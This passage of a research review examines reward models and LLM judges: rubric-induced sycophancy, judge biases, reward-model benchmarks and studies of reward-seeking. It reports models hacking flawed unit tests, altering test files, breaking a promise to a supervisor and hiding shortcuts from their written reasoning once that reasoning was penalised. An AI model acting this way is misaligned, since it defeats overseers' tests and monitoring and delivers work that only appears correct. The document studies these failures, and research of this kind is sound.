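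After 1,000 training steps, the researchers gave every model the same 3,328 messages, which they had designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Their sycophancy grader then marked the answers. It used a different prompt from the training judge's and had labels showing whether each user's claim was valid.

| Judge used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Rubrics stressing the value | 39.9% |
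| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Rubrics stressing its opposite | 36.9% |

For all 20 values, the model trained to respect the value inappropriately agreed more often than the model trained on its opposite, which is very unlikely to be chance. The average gap between the paired models grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000. It was still growing when training stopped, so a longer run might have widened it further.

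Three points is still a small effect, given that one judge rewarded answers for avoiding corrections and the other rewarded them for making corrections. With either judge, more than a third of the answers agreed inappropriately, so most of that agreement must have had some other source, presumably the starting model. The training was also light, since at 16 prompts per step the model saw only about half of the 30,823 available prompts.

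A rubric's wording was a poor guide to the size of its effect. The "user compliance" rubric was the bluntest, since the best answers under it never push back. Its gap was 3.7 points, against 6.0 for supportiveness and 4.0 for social harmony. Under the mentorship rubric, the judge was supposed to prefer answers without harsh corrections, but that model ended up slightly less sycophantic than the one with the neutral judge. Each model's rate has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the order of the rubrics may be partly noise.

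Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, and the gaps went in both directions. Stressing "self-expression" increased inappropriate agreement, while stressing "clinical precision" or "data responsibility" reduced it. The rubric for data responsibility penalised answers that validate false information to please the user, so it worked as a rule against sycophancy. The three-point gap therefore shows that a developer can cause sycophancy by accident, with a value that nobody would object to, but it doesn't show what a typical rubric would do.

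Even the rubric for a randomly chosen value could contain an alarming sentence. Under the rubric for environmental consciousness, the best answers affirm a user's environmental framing "even when scientific evidence is mixed or contested". An attentive reader would catch this bias before training, but in a reward model it would be hidden in the weights, and someone would have to think of testing for it.

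The obvious fix is to reword the sentence, for instance to ask for corrections that are kind in tone but clear about the facts. The researchers showed that bad wording can do harm, but they did not retrain a model on a reworded rubric to test whether the fix works.

### Order, length and the judge's own style

Even with a well-written rubric, LLM judges have biases of their own. A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. In a 2026 test that asked models to choose between two research proposals, swapping the order changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Developers commonly ask twice, once in each order, and average the two probabilities for each answer. But the models most sensitive to order also agreed less with human experts after averaging, so order sensitivity may be a sign of weak judgment that averaging doesn't fix. Judges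 that score one answer at a time, as in the rubric experiment, avoid this order bias.

Length is harder to deal with, because a longer answer may really be better. In the clearest measurement, which is now old, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*) asked a version of GPT-4 for either concise or wordy answers and had an LLM judge compare them to a fixed set of answers. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the wordy ones 64.3%. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Current judges may be less affected by length, but developers should check this for their own judge and rubric.

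Judges also tend to prefer their own answers. This isn't always a bias, since a strong model's own answers may be the best available. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two cases using questions with checkable answers. Much of the preference was deserved, but models still favoured their own answers in cases where they were wrong. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this bias. The bias matters most when a developer uses the same model as the judge and as the starting point for the policy, because the judge will then tend to approve of mistakes the policy already makes.

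### Judging research proposals

These biases could be tolerable if AI judges otherwise applied standards well. Judges often do when the standard is narrow, as the sycophancy grader's close match with human verdicts suggests.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a much vaguer standard: which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

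All ten researchers had the same written rubric, but before the discussions they agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Some had misread a proposal. Others disagreed about whether a technique would work, or gave different weight to importance and novelty. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher still felt strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from confident judgments in which the two scores were at least 2 points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the label on 77% of them.

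The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%. Most other leading models were close to chance, and the lowest scored about 41%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, but the gap between the models and the researchers is fairly clear.

One cause of the errors was that the models often ignored an instruction in the rubric. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to measure whether a defence works in practice, and the rubric told the models not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. When both proposals answered the same question, the models based their explanations mainly on that question 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question from the prompt improved accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs.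 If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same settings, it was right on only about four of the 18, far worse than guessing.

An AI judge can have a clear instruction and still apply a different standard. But Baig and colleagues found that most models did better with the rubric than without it. They also showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, but the models often used these to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. This resembles the shortcuts that reward models learn from preference pairs.

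This kind of judgment does not seem to come with general ability. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. More reasoning may help in some cases. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but no other model improved reliably.

The 60% accuracy doesn't generalize to all uses of LLM judges, because research proposals are unusually hard to assess and the labels are the opinions of ten people. A reader of the *TASTE* forum post objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The low score is mainly a reason for caution about using LLM judges when judgments can't be checked and people need discussion before they agree.

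### Which faults remain

A written standard removes some of the faults in annotators' choices. Arena voters can be defending a claim they made in their own question, and using an LLM judge avoids this. A developer can also apply one policy on refusals to all the data instead of pooling datasets that reward opposite behaviour.

Other faults reappear in the rubric's wording. When hundreds of people label responses, they each decide how far kindness should give way to correction, and their individual quirks partly cancel out. A rubric's author makes that decision alone, so one careless sentence affects every score. If a language model writes the rubric, as in the rubric experiment, the wording may reflect preferences the model had already learned from human labels.

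A written rubric also doesn't make up for gaps in the judge's knowledge. A rule to correct users' mistakes works only when the judge can detect them, and training against the judge rewards the errors it misses. A reward model trained on sensible annotators' choices has the same difficulty detecting mistakes.

A rubric is much easier to test than a set of labels. Before training, a developer can run the AI judge on pairs of answers to a mistaken user, where one answer politely corrects the mistake and the other agrees with it. If the judge prefers the answer that agrees, the developer can change the rubric's wording and test it again the same day. The pairs should include mistakes that the judge would probably make itself, and people who know the subject would have to write those.

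## Does a trained model follow the intended value or the grader's approval?

Suppose a developer gets the rubric right, and the trained policy politely corrects users' mistakes in every test. The policy may have learned to correct mistakes, or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of policy write the same answers as long as the grader rewards corrections, so the developer can't tell from the answers or the scores which one training produced.

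The difference between following the intended value and following the grader's approval appears when the grader is absent or has a flaw that the policy can predict. A policy that has learned to correct mistakes should still correct them in a private conversation that looks nothing like a test. A policy that has learned to predict the grader's approval might not, and if it predicted that the grader rewarded agreement, it would agree with the user.

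Counterexamples can correct some wrongly learned rules, as they did for some reward-model shortcuts. If an agent learns to run to the right because the coin it should collect is always there, developers can move the coin. Counterexamples may not correct a policy that predicts the grader's scores, because the grader scores the new examples too. If the policy predicts those scores correctly, it still does well.

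Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition applies whether the model seeks approval as an end in itself or to protect some other aim, for instance to avoid being changed by further training.

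### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A coding model may learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" because this raised its score in training, and a chat model could become flattering because a faulty reward model made flattering answers more probable. Both are cases of reward hacking, but neither requires the model to represent the grader. Conversely, a reward-seeker whose grader makes no mistakes does exactly what the developer wants.

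After correcting the grader, a developer can retrain the model to remove a narrow habit such as skipping tests. Retraining would also improve the behaviour of a reward-seeking model, but perhaps only where the model predicts that the corrected grader will score it.

### Why asking the model is not enough

Some models mention graders in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before an answer. In one test, a late checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 had to give a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

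Such reasoning is good evidence when it appears, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cites Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that it was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading.

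Stating the grader's preference in the prompt creates a different problem, because capable models recognise the test. In one transcript, a model's decision to side with users looks like loyalty to them, but its reasoning shows that it made this choice because it expected graders to reward it.

A small experiment by the forum writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, is similarly ambiguous. One added line told the model that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. On a task designed to tempt models to cheat, the line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it expected someone to score it, or it may have taken the line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it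 very tentative.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed by training it on synthetic documents. For each claim, they had a language model write about 4,600 articles, memos, papers and other texts that treated the claim as fact. The model under test then learned to predict this text, much as in pretraining.

Most of the claims concerned trivial points of coding style. One set of documents implied that OpenAI's automatic code grader scores list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) higher than for-loops. Others concerned single versus double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. The documents never described how AI models respond to these preferences, so that the model could not imitate the description.

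A single belief of this kind would not be enough to show that the model seeks reward. If it starts writing comprehensions after learning that the grader rewards them, it may be seeking reward, but it may also have inferred that users like them, or the documents may just have brought comprehensions to mind. The researchers ran into this problem in early trials, when they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents saying that EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted comprehensions.

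They therefore made the documents conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader rewards comprehensions − rate when the grader rewards loops

The table uses invented rates.

| Model | Grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
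|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 20% | +70 points |
| Follows users | 20% | 90% | −70 points |
| Follows neither | 60% | 60% | 0 |

If the documents raise the rate merely by mentioning comprehensions, it should rise in both copies and the gap should stay near zero. Other versions replace users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When averaging over several features, the researchers measure the gap in log-odds, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further.

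### Checking the gap on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap measures what it should by training three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gap favoured the party each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users.

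On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The original model had also favoured the grader, and the training moved the gap towards users. A positive gap alone is therefore weak evidence about what a model mainly follows, and a change in the gap during training is more informative.

A second check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded for passing unit tests (small programs that check code). Both had learned to alter the test files instead of solving the problems. After this training, the average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected Kimi less.

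The documents did not mention altering test files. Learning only to alter test files would not explain why the models changed their coding style to suit the grader, so the training seems to have taught something broader. But this evidence comes from two models, and the change was small in one of them.

### The o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. None of them was the o3 that OpenAI released. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of coding feature and conflicting parties, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

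The gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from documents, those gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on the short Python problems and on a task about a broken promise, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main task sets.

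The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
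|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Before seeing any documents, it already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents about completion changed little. Nearly all the gap comes from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty. That copy usually kept its promise even though, according to its documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

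### What the grader gap leaves open

The beliefs are artificial, and some are absurd, such as an executive order on quotation marks. Documents about the grader may also be more convincing than documents about users. That would distort every gap, but it can't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints trained on the same documents. A small gap is harder to interpret, because a model sometimes fails to recall the documents during a task. The team also had to refine its documents and training a good deal before the results became reliable.

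Coding style is a convenient test because neither option is better, but this also means a model can follow the grader's preference without writing worse code. The honesty tests are more worrying, but there are only two of them. All the evidence that the tendency to follow the grader grows during training comes from a single run.

The biggest limitation in applying this evidence to preference learning is that the grader in the documents is an automatic code grader, not a reward model trained on people's choices. Coding tasks often contain clear clues about what the grader checks, such as a visible set of tests, so a model can earn more reward by predicting the grader. A chat policy gets fewer clues about which responses its reward model scores highly, and it could learn to produce those responses without representing a grader at all.

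Researchers could apply the method to sycophancy. They would train one copy of a chat model on documents in which graders reward corrections and users prefer reassurance, and another copy on documents in which the reverse is true. If the first copy corrected users' false claims much more often than the second, its honesty would depend on the grader's preferences. If the two copies behaved alike and could both recall the documents, the model's sycophancy would look more like an ordinary habit.

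### Learning to predict the grader

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied how a model comes to understand its grader during training. They call three abilities together PRIME: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the grader will accept it, and spotting a flaw that would make the grader accept a wrong one.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests it passed. The test program had three flaws. One let the model pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, including the right answer. The researchers measured true quality with a fuller test program that played no part in the reward. At each checkpoint, they also showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked about each of the three abilities.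 Two other language models scored its replies.

| Development | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judges whether solutions are correct | 27 |
| Predicts what the grader accepts | 47 |
| Identifies flaws to exploit | 103 |
| Hacks regularly (at least 25% of solutions) | 164 |

The pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%, while the rate on the fuller tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82% of its hacked solutions as correct. By step 200, that share had fallen to 14%, and the reasoning described 74% as wrong. So the model may at first have mistaken hacks for correct solutions, but later it could tell them apart and still produced hacks.

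PRIME scores also predicted hacking before it became common. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high scores were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the fuller tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%. But the model still showed all three abilities on about 73% of the hacked solutions in the fixed set, almost the same share as before. After they switched it back to the flawed tests, regular hacking returned within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to develop the first time.

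This shows that removing a behaviour can leave the knowledge behind it intact, but PRIME measures only what a model knows about its grader, not what the model aims for. A careful programmer can know which bugs a set of tests would miss and still try to write correct code. The model that wrote honest code under the fuller tests might have gone back to solving the problems, or it might have been writing what it predicted a better grader would accept. The quick relapse fits the second explanation, though retraining could also revive a recently suppressed habit in a model that has no representation of a grader. Measuring the grader gap while the model was writing honest code would help to separate the two explanations.

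The researchers also suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities. This lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and hardly affected coding accuracy when no grader was involved, which suggests the model was using these abilities to hack. But it also increased ordinary failures, so the researchers do not offer it as a remedy. The study covers only coding problems with known flaws.

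### A penalty on written reasoning

Beigi and colleagues found by direct questioning that the model recognized exploits, but about a third of that recognition was missing from its written reasoning. Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

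Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, according to a longer passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention its hacks less often. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

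OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had reported much the same effect in a deliberate experiment. Penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent.

Neither result requires a reward-seeking model. Training makes any trait that scores well more common, including innocent-looking reasoning if hacks that use it score higher than hacks with frank reasoning. But the penalty removes much of the evidence developers would use to detect reward-seeking.

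The damage from grading a model's reasoning seems to depend on how strongly the reasoning affects the score. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how well the reasoning revealed misbehaviour. Redwood Research reviewed the evidence and mostly agreed, since seeing the reasoning appeared to change the graders' scores very little. But the tests could have missed a rare change, such as a model no longer mentioning a harmful goal that had appeared in 0.1% of its reasoning. Redwood adds that later models could inherit such an omission through their training data.

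## Do benchmark scores predict what a reward model will teach?

Developers can see what a reward model teaches a policy only after training the policy. A training run costs far more than a test, so they try to spot bad reward models beforehand with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts and answers with the better answers labeled.

Ai2's *RewardBench*, released in 2024, set the format for later reward model benchmarks. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. According to the *RewardBench* paper, the worse answers have subtle but checkable faults, such as a bug or a false statement. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher, and its accuracy is the share of items it gets right.

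A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers, but a policy's answers change as it trains. Suppose a reward model gets 95% of items right but gives its highest scores to answers that repeat the user's question ten times. If no answer in the benchmark does that, the fault doesn't lower the model's accuracy, but a policy could still learn to give such answers during training.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the gaps between scores. A reward model that scores every better answer 0.01 points above the worse one has 100% accuracy, but training against it with β = 1 would raise the odds of the better answer by only 1%.

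### How RewardBench 2 works

Ai2 released *RewardBench 2* in June 2025. The first version reused prompts from existing tests, which developers might also have used in training. About 70% of the new version's 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished requests that people typed to a chatbot. In most domains, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the first version. The new version also adds domains for factuality, precise instructions and ties.

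| Domain | Prompts | What a right answer does | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two LLM judges that agreed |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | LLM judge with rubrics, then a manual check |
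| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | The wrong answers respond to altered questions |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | The researchers |

The ties domain is the only one that takes into account the size of the gaps between scores. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score all seven colours above every wrong answer. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gaps among the right ones.

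Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version of the benchmark. The best average in the paper was 84.1%, from a Skywork reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, scored 79.5%. No model in the table exceeded 66.3% on precise instructions.

Scores on some other benchmarks are now close to the maximum. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists results on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can recognise better content despite differences in style. The highest score is 96.0%, from another version of the same Skywork model.

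### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning give different answers

Ai2's researchers first compared benchmark scores with best-of-N results for 113 reward models. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. The researchers used a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many questions right that the reward model's pick hardly mattered.

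This strong correlation is not very surprising, since choosing among 16 ordinary answers is much like choosing among four. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the model's answers change as it trains. The researchers trained Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter Ai2 model, with PPO against each of 17 reward models. Before this training, Tulu 3 averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows six of the 17 results. A reward model has a matching base if it was built from a version of Tulu 3.

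| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-N result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching base, highest score | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Matching base, second-lowest score among the nine strong models | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Matching base, lowest score among the nine strong models | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Matching base, best of three deliberately bad models | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Matching base, worst of three deliberately bad models | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
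| Different base, highest score | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine strong reward models with a matching base model, trained on prompts like those used in PPO, had benchmark scores ranging from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score produced the best policy, and the correlation between benchmark and policy scores across the nine was slightly negative, at about −0.26.

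The benchmark did identify the three reward models that the researchers had deliberately spoiled by reversing labels in their training data. Training against the worst of them lowered the policy's score by 16 points. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to reject very poor reward models, but not to choose among decent ones.

Even this comparison may hide differences, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs. A policy that improved and then collapsed could look as good as one that kept improving.

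### Matching the reward model to the policy

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score also had the highest best-of-N result, yet the policy trained against it barely improved on its starting score. This reward model was built from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama model instead of Tulu 3. Two other Llama-based reward models also gave poor results. Tulu 3 and the instruction-tuned Llama descend from the same pretrained model, so the difference in their later training was apparently enough to cause the poor results.

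The choice of prompts also seemed to matter. Two reward models had a matching base but were trained on a different set of prompts from the one used in PPO. Their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5, lower than all nine policies whose reward models matched in both base and prompts.

The mismatched reward models could evidently rank Tulu 3's ordinary answers, because Tulu 3 also wrote the answers for the best-of-N test. The problem presumably appears as training changes the policy's answers, but the researchers did not establish what goes wrong. They advise developers to apply the method behind a leading reward model to their own base model, rather than use the leading model itself.

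Switching to another benchmark would not have helped. Across the 17 reward models, *RewardBench 2* scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on four other benchmark measures, and the mismatched models also scored highly on those measures.

A narrow benchmark that tests what the developer will later measure can predict a policy's results better than a general one. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%.

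### Some mistakes matter more than others

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified setting that some do no harm. If two poor answers score below the policy's current average, training generally makes both less common, so it hardly matters which one the reward model ranks higher.

A mistake in the reward can even help a policy learn. In one simulation, the best answer earned a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. The policy initially wrote the mediocre answer more often than the best one. With these correct rewards, it soon wrote the mediocre answer almost every time and then stalled. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

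They then trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, treating scores from another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true quality. A version of accuracy that ignores probably harmless mistakes usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy. But no version had a correlation above 0.4 with how much the language models improved, and some correlations were negative.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar gap with LLM judges of short stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every model size than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. For one reasoning judge, a saved copy with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later copy with 82.3%.

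Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods. "Better" was also defined by a larger verdict-only judge from the same model family, whose labels had been used to train all the others. A different judge, comparing stories from the two kinds of policy, preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. One of the winning policies began 94% of its stories with the same line.

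### Checking a judge's reasons

When an LLM judge explains its verdict, researchers can check the explanation too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and lists practical advice, while the other is cold and tells the user to practise more. A judge that prefers the sympathetic answer because it has bullet points reaches the right verdict for a bad reason.

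The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each item in three benchmarks, using human reviewers' comments where they existed. Gemini then checked whether each judge's explanation matched the reference. The Fidelity Score counts an item only if the judge's verdict and explanation are both right.

Two open judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, gave correct verdicts at almost the same rate on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences (74.7% and 74.1%). But 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with explanations that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. When Lai and colleagues trained the same starting policy against each judge, the reward rose in both runs. The policy trained against Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed.

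On HelpSteer3, plain accuracy correlated at 0.37 with the trained policies' average performance, and the Fidelity Score at 0.95. These figures appear to rest on only seven judges, and most of the difference between them comes from one, RRM-32B. Recalculating from the published results for the other six gives 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.90 for the Fidelity Score.

A training experiment gives better evidence that the explanations matter. The researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter judge to give correct verdicts and another to give correct verdicts with matching explanations. The two judges had nearly the same plain accuracy on HelpSteer3 (72.9% and 73.1%), but the policies trained against the first averaged 57.6, while those trained against the second averaged 59.7. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the averages were 59.4 and 61.7.

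Gemini both wrote the references and checked the matches, so the Fidelity Score may partly measure how much a judge reasons like Gemini. On a version of *RewardBench 2* that uses pairs of answers, GPT-5's chat model had the highest accuracy, at 93.4%, but Gemini 3 Pro had the highest Fidelity Score, at 90.4%. An explanation may also sound right without being what led the judge to its verdict.

### Predicting one person's preferences

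*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which of two good answers suits a particular user. Its 2,830 questions come from a dataset that lists what each user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer an average of at least 4.5 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but for meeting the user's wishes they gave the first kind about 4.9 and the second about 1.5.

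Gemini 3 Flash was also the most accurate judge, at 72% to 76% depending on the subject. When the researchers gave it the list of what the user wanted, its accuracy rose to 98% to 99%.

The main test gave the models no information about the user, so the lower figures do not quite measure personalisation. The models could do better than guessing only because personal wishes overlap with general ideas of a good answer. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Predicting the user's wishes from those questions, then giving the reward model the predictions, restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

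Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to choose among 16 answers (best-of-N) and to train a very small policy with PPO. They compared the benchmark's ranking of the reward models with the ranking by these results, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. These values were higher than for two older personalised benchmarks, but with only six reward models, chance often produces correlations of this size.

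The result depends heavily on one reward model. It was the least accurate of the six, and no better than guessing in one subject area, yet it came second in both later tests. Leaving it out raises the PPO correlation from 0.37 to 0.90. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, and four of the six policies ended up worse than the starting model in at least one subject area. The ranking may therefore partly reflect which training runs broke down.

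### When the labels themselves are in doubt

Accuracy measures agreement with a benchmark's labels, so it can't show that the labels are right. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items in which the user is mistaken, and its annotators preferred the flattering answer in 20 of them. A reward model that always picks the correction scores 80%, while one that picks the annotators' choice every time, including the 20 flattering answers, scores 100%. If the same annotators later rate policies trained with these reward models, they may also prefer the more flattering policy, which would make the benchmark seem to predict training results very well.

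Several of these experiments are weaker because they use the same judge for both labels and evaluation. Shang and colleagues used ArmoRM both to decide which rankings were correct and to measure how much the policies improved. Raychev and colleagues used one judge both to label the training data and to rate the resulting stories. A strong correlation in such a study would show that a reward model can pass a judge's preferences on to a policy, but not that those preferences are sound.

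Labels from an independent source avoid this problem. A program can check whether an answer contains the letter "u", whatever annotators think of the answer. For factual claims, people can check each answer against reliable sources instead of picking the one they like. A developer worried about sycophancy could label answers to users who hold mistaken beliefs this way, then apply the same check to the policy's answers after a short training run.

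Some tests need no new labels. A reward model should give much the same ranking when someone rewords both answers without changing their meaning. Ma and colleagues tried this with their six reward models, and accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points. This test can reveal that a reward model depends on particular wording, but one that consistently prefers flattery would still pass.

Contested values are harder to test because no outside source can supply the right answer. Ai2's researchers left subjective questions out of the safety domain of *RewardBench 2* to avoid imposing one view of how a model should respond. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but a high safety score is little evidence of how a reward model treats a user's contested moral claims.

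## Can a reward model's values be read and corrected from inside?

Benchmark accuracy doesn't show whether an answer scored well because it was honest or because it sounded polite. Exhaustive token search, which ranks one-word answers, reveals a little more. The features found in labels describe what annotators rewarded, which may differ from what a model learned. Researchers have tried several other ways to put the preferences behind the scores into words, and some have used similar tools to edit reward models after training.

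### Regressing the scores on features

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small open reward model with 435 million parameters. The earlier version was trained on three datasets covering tasks such as summarising, and the later version was also trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo tagged the HH-RLHF dialogues for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the values that the dataset's designers wanted to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were ones that a reward model might learn by accident.

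They then fitted a regression to the reward model's scores:

score = baseline for the prompt + sum of (weight × tag) + error

A tag is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The weight estimates how many points the feature adds to the score when the other tagged features stay the same. Each prompt needs its own baseline because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix a zero point for the scores. With two answers per prompt, the regression in effect fits the difference between their scores.

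Training on HH-RLHF raised the weight on harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the weight on eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. After training, the model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, so harmlessness made a substantial difference to the score.

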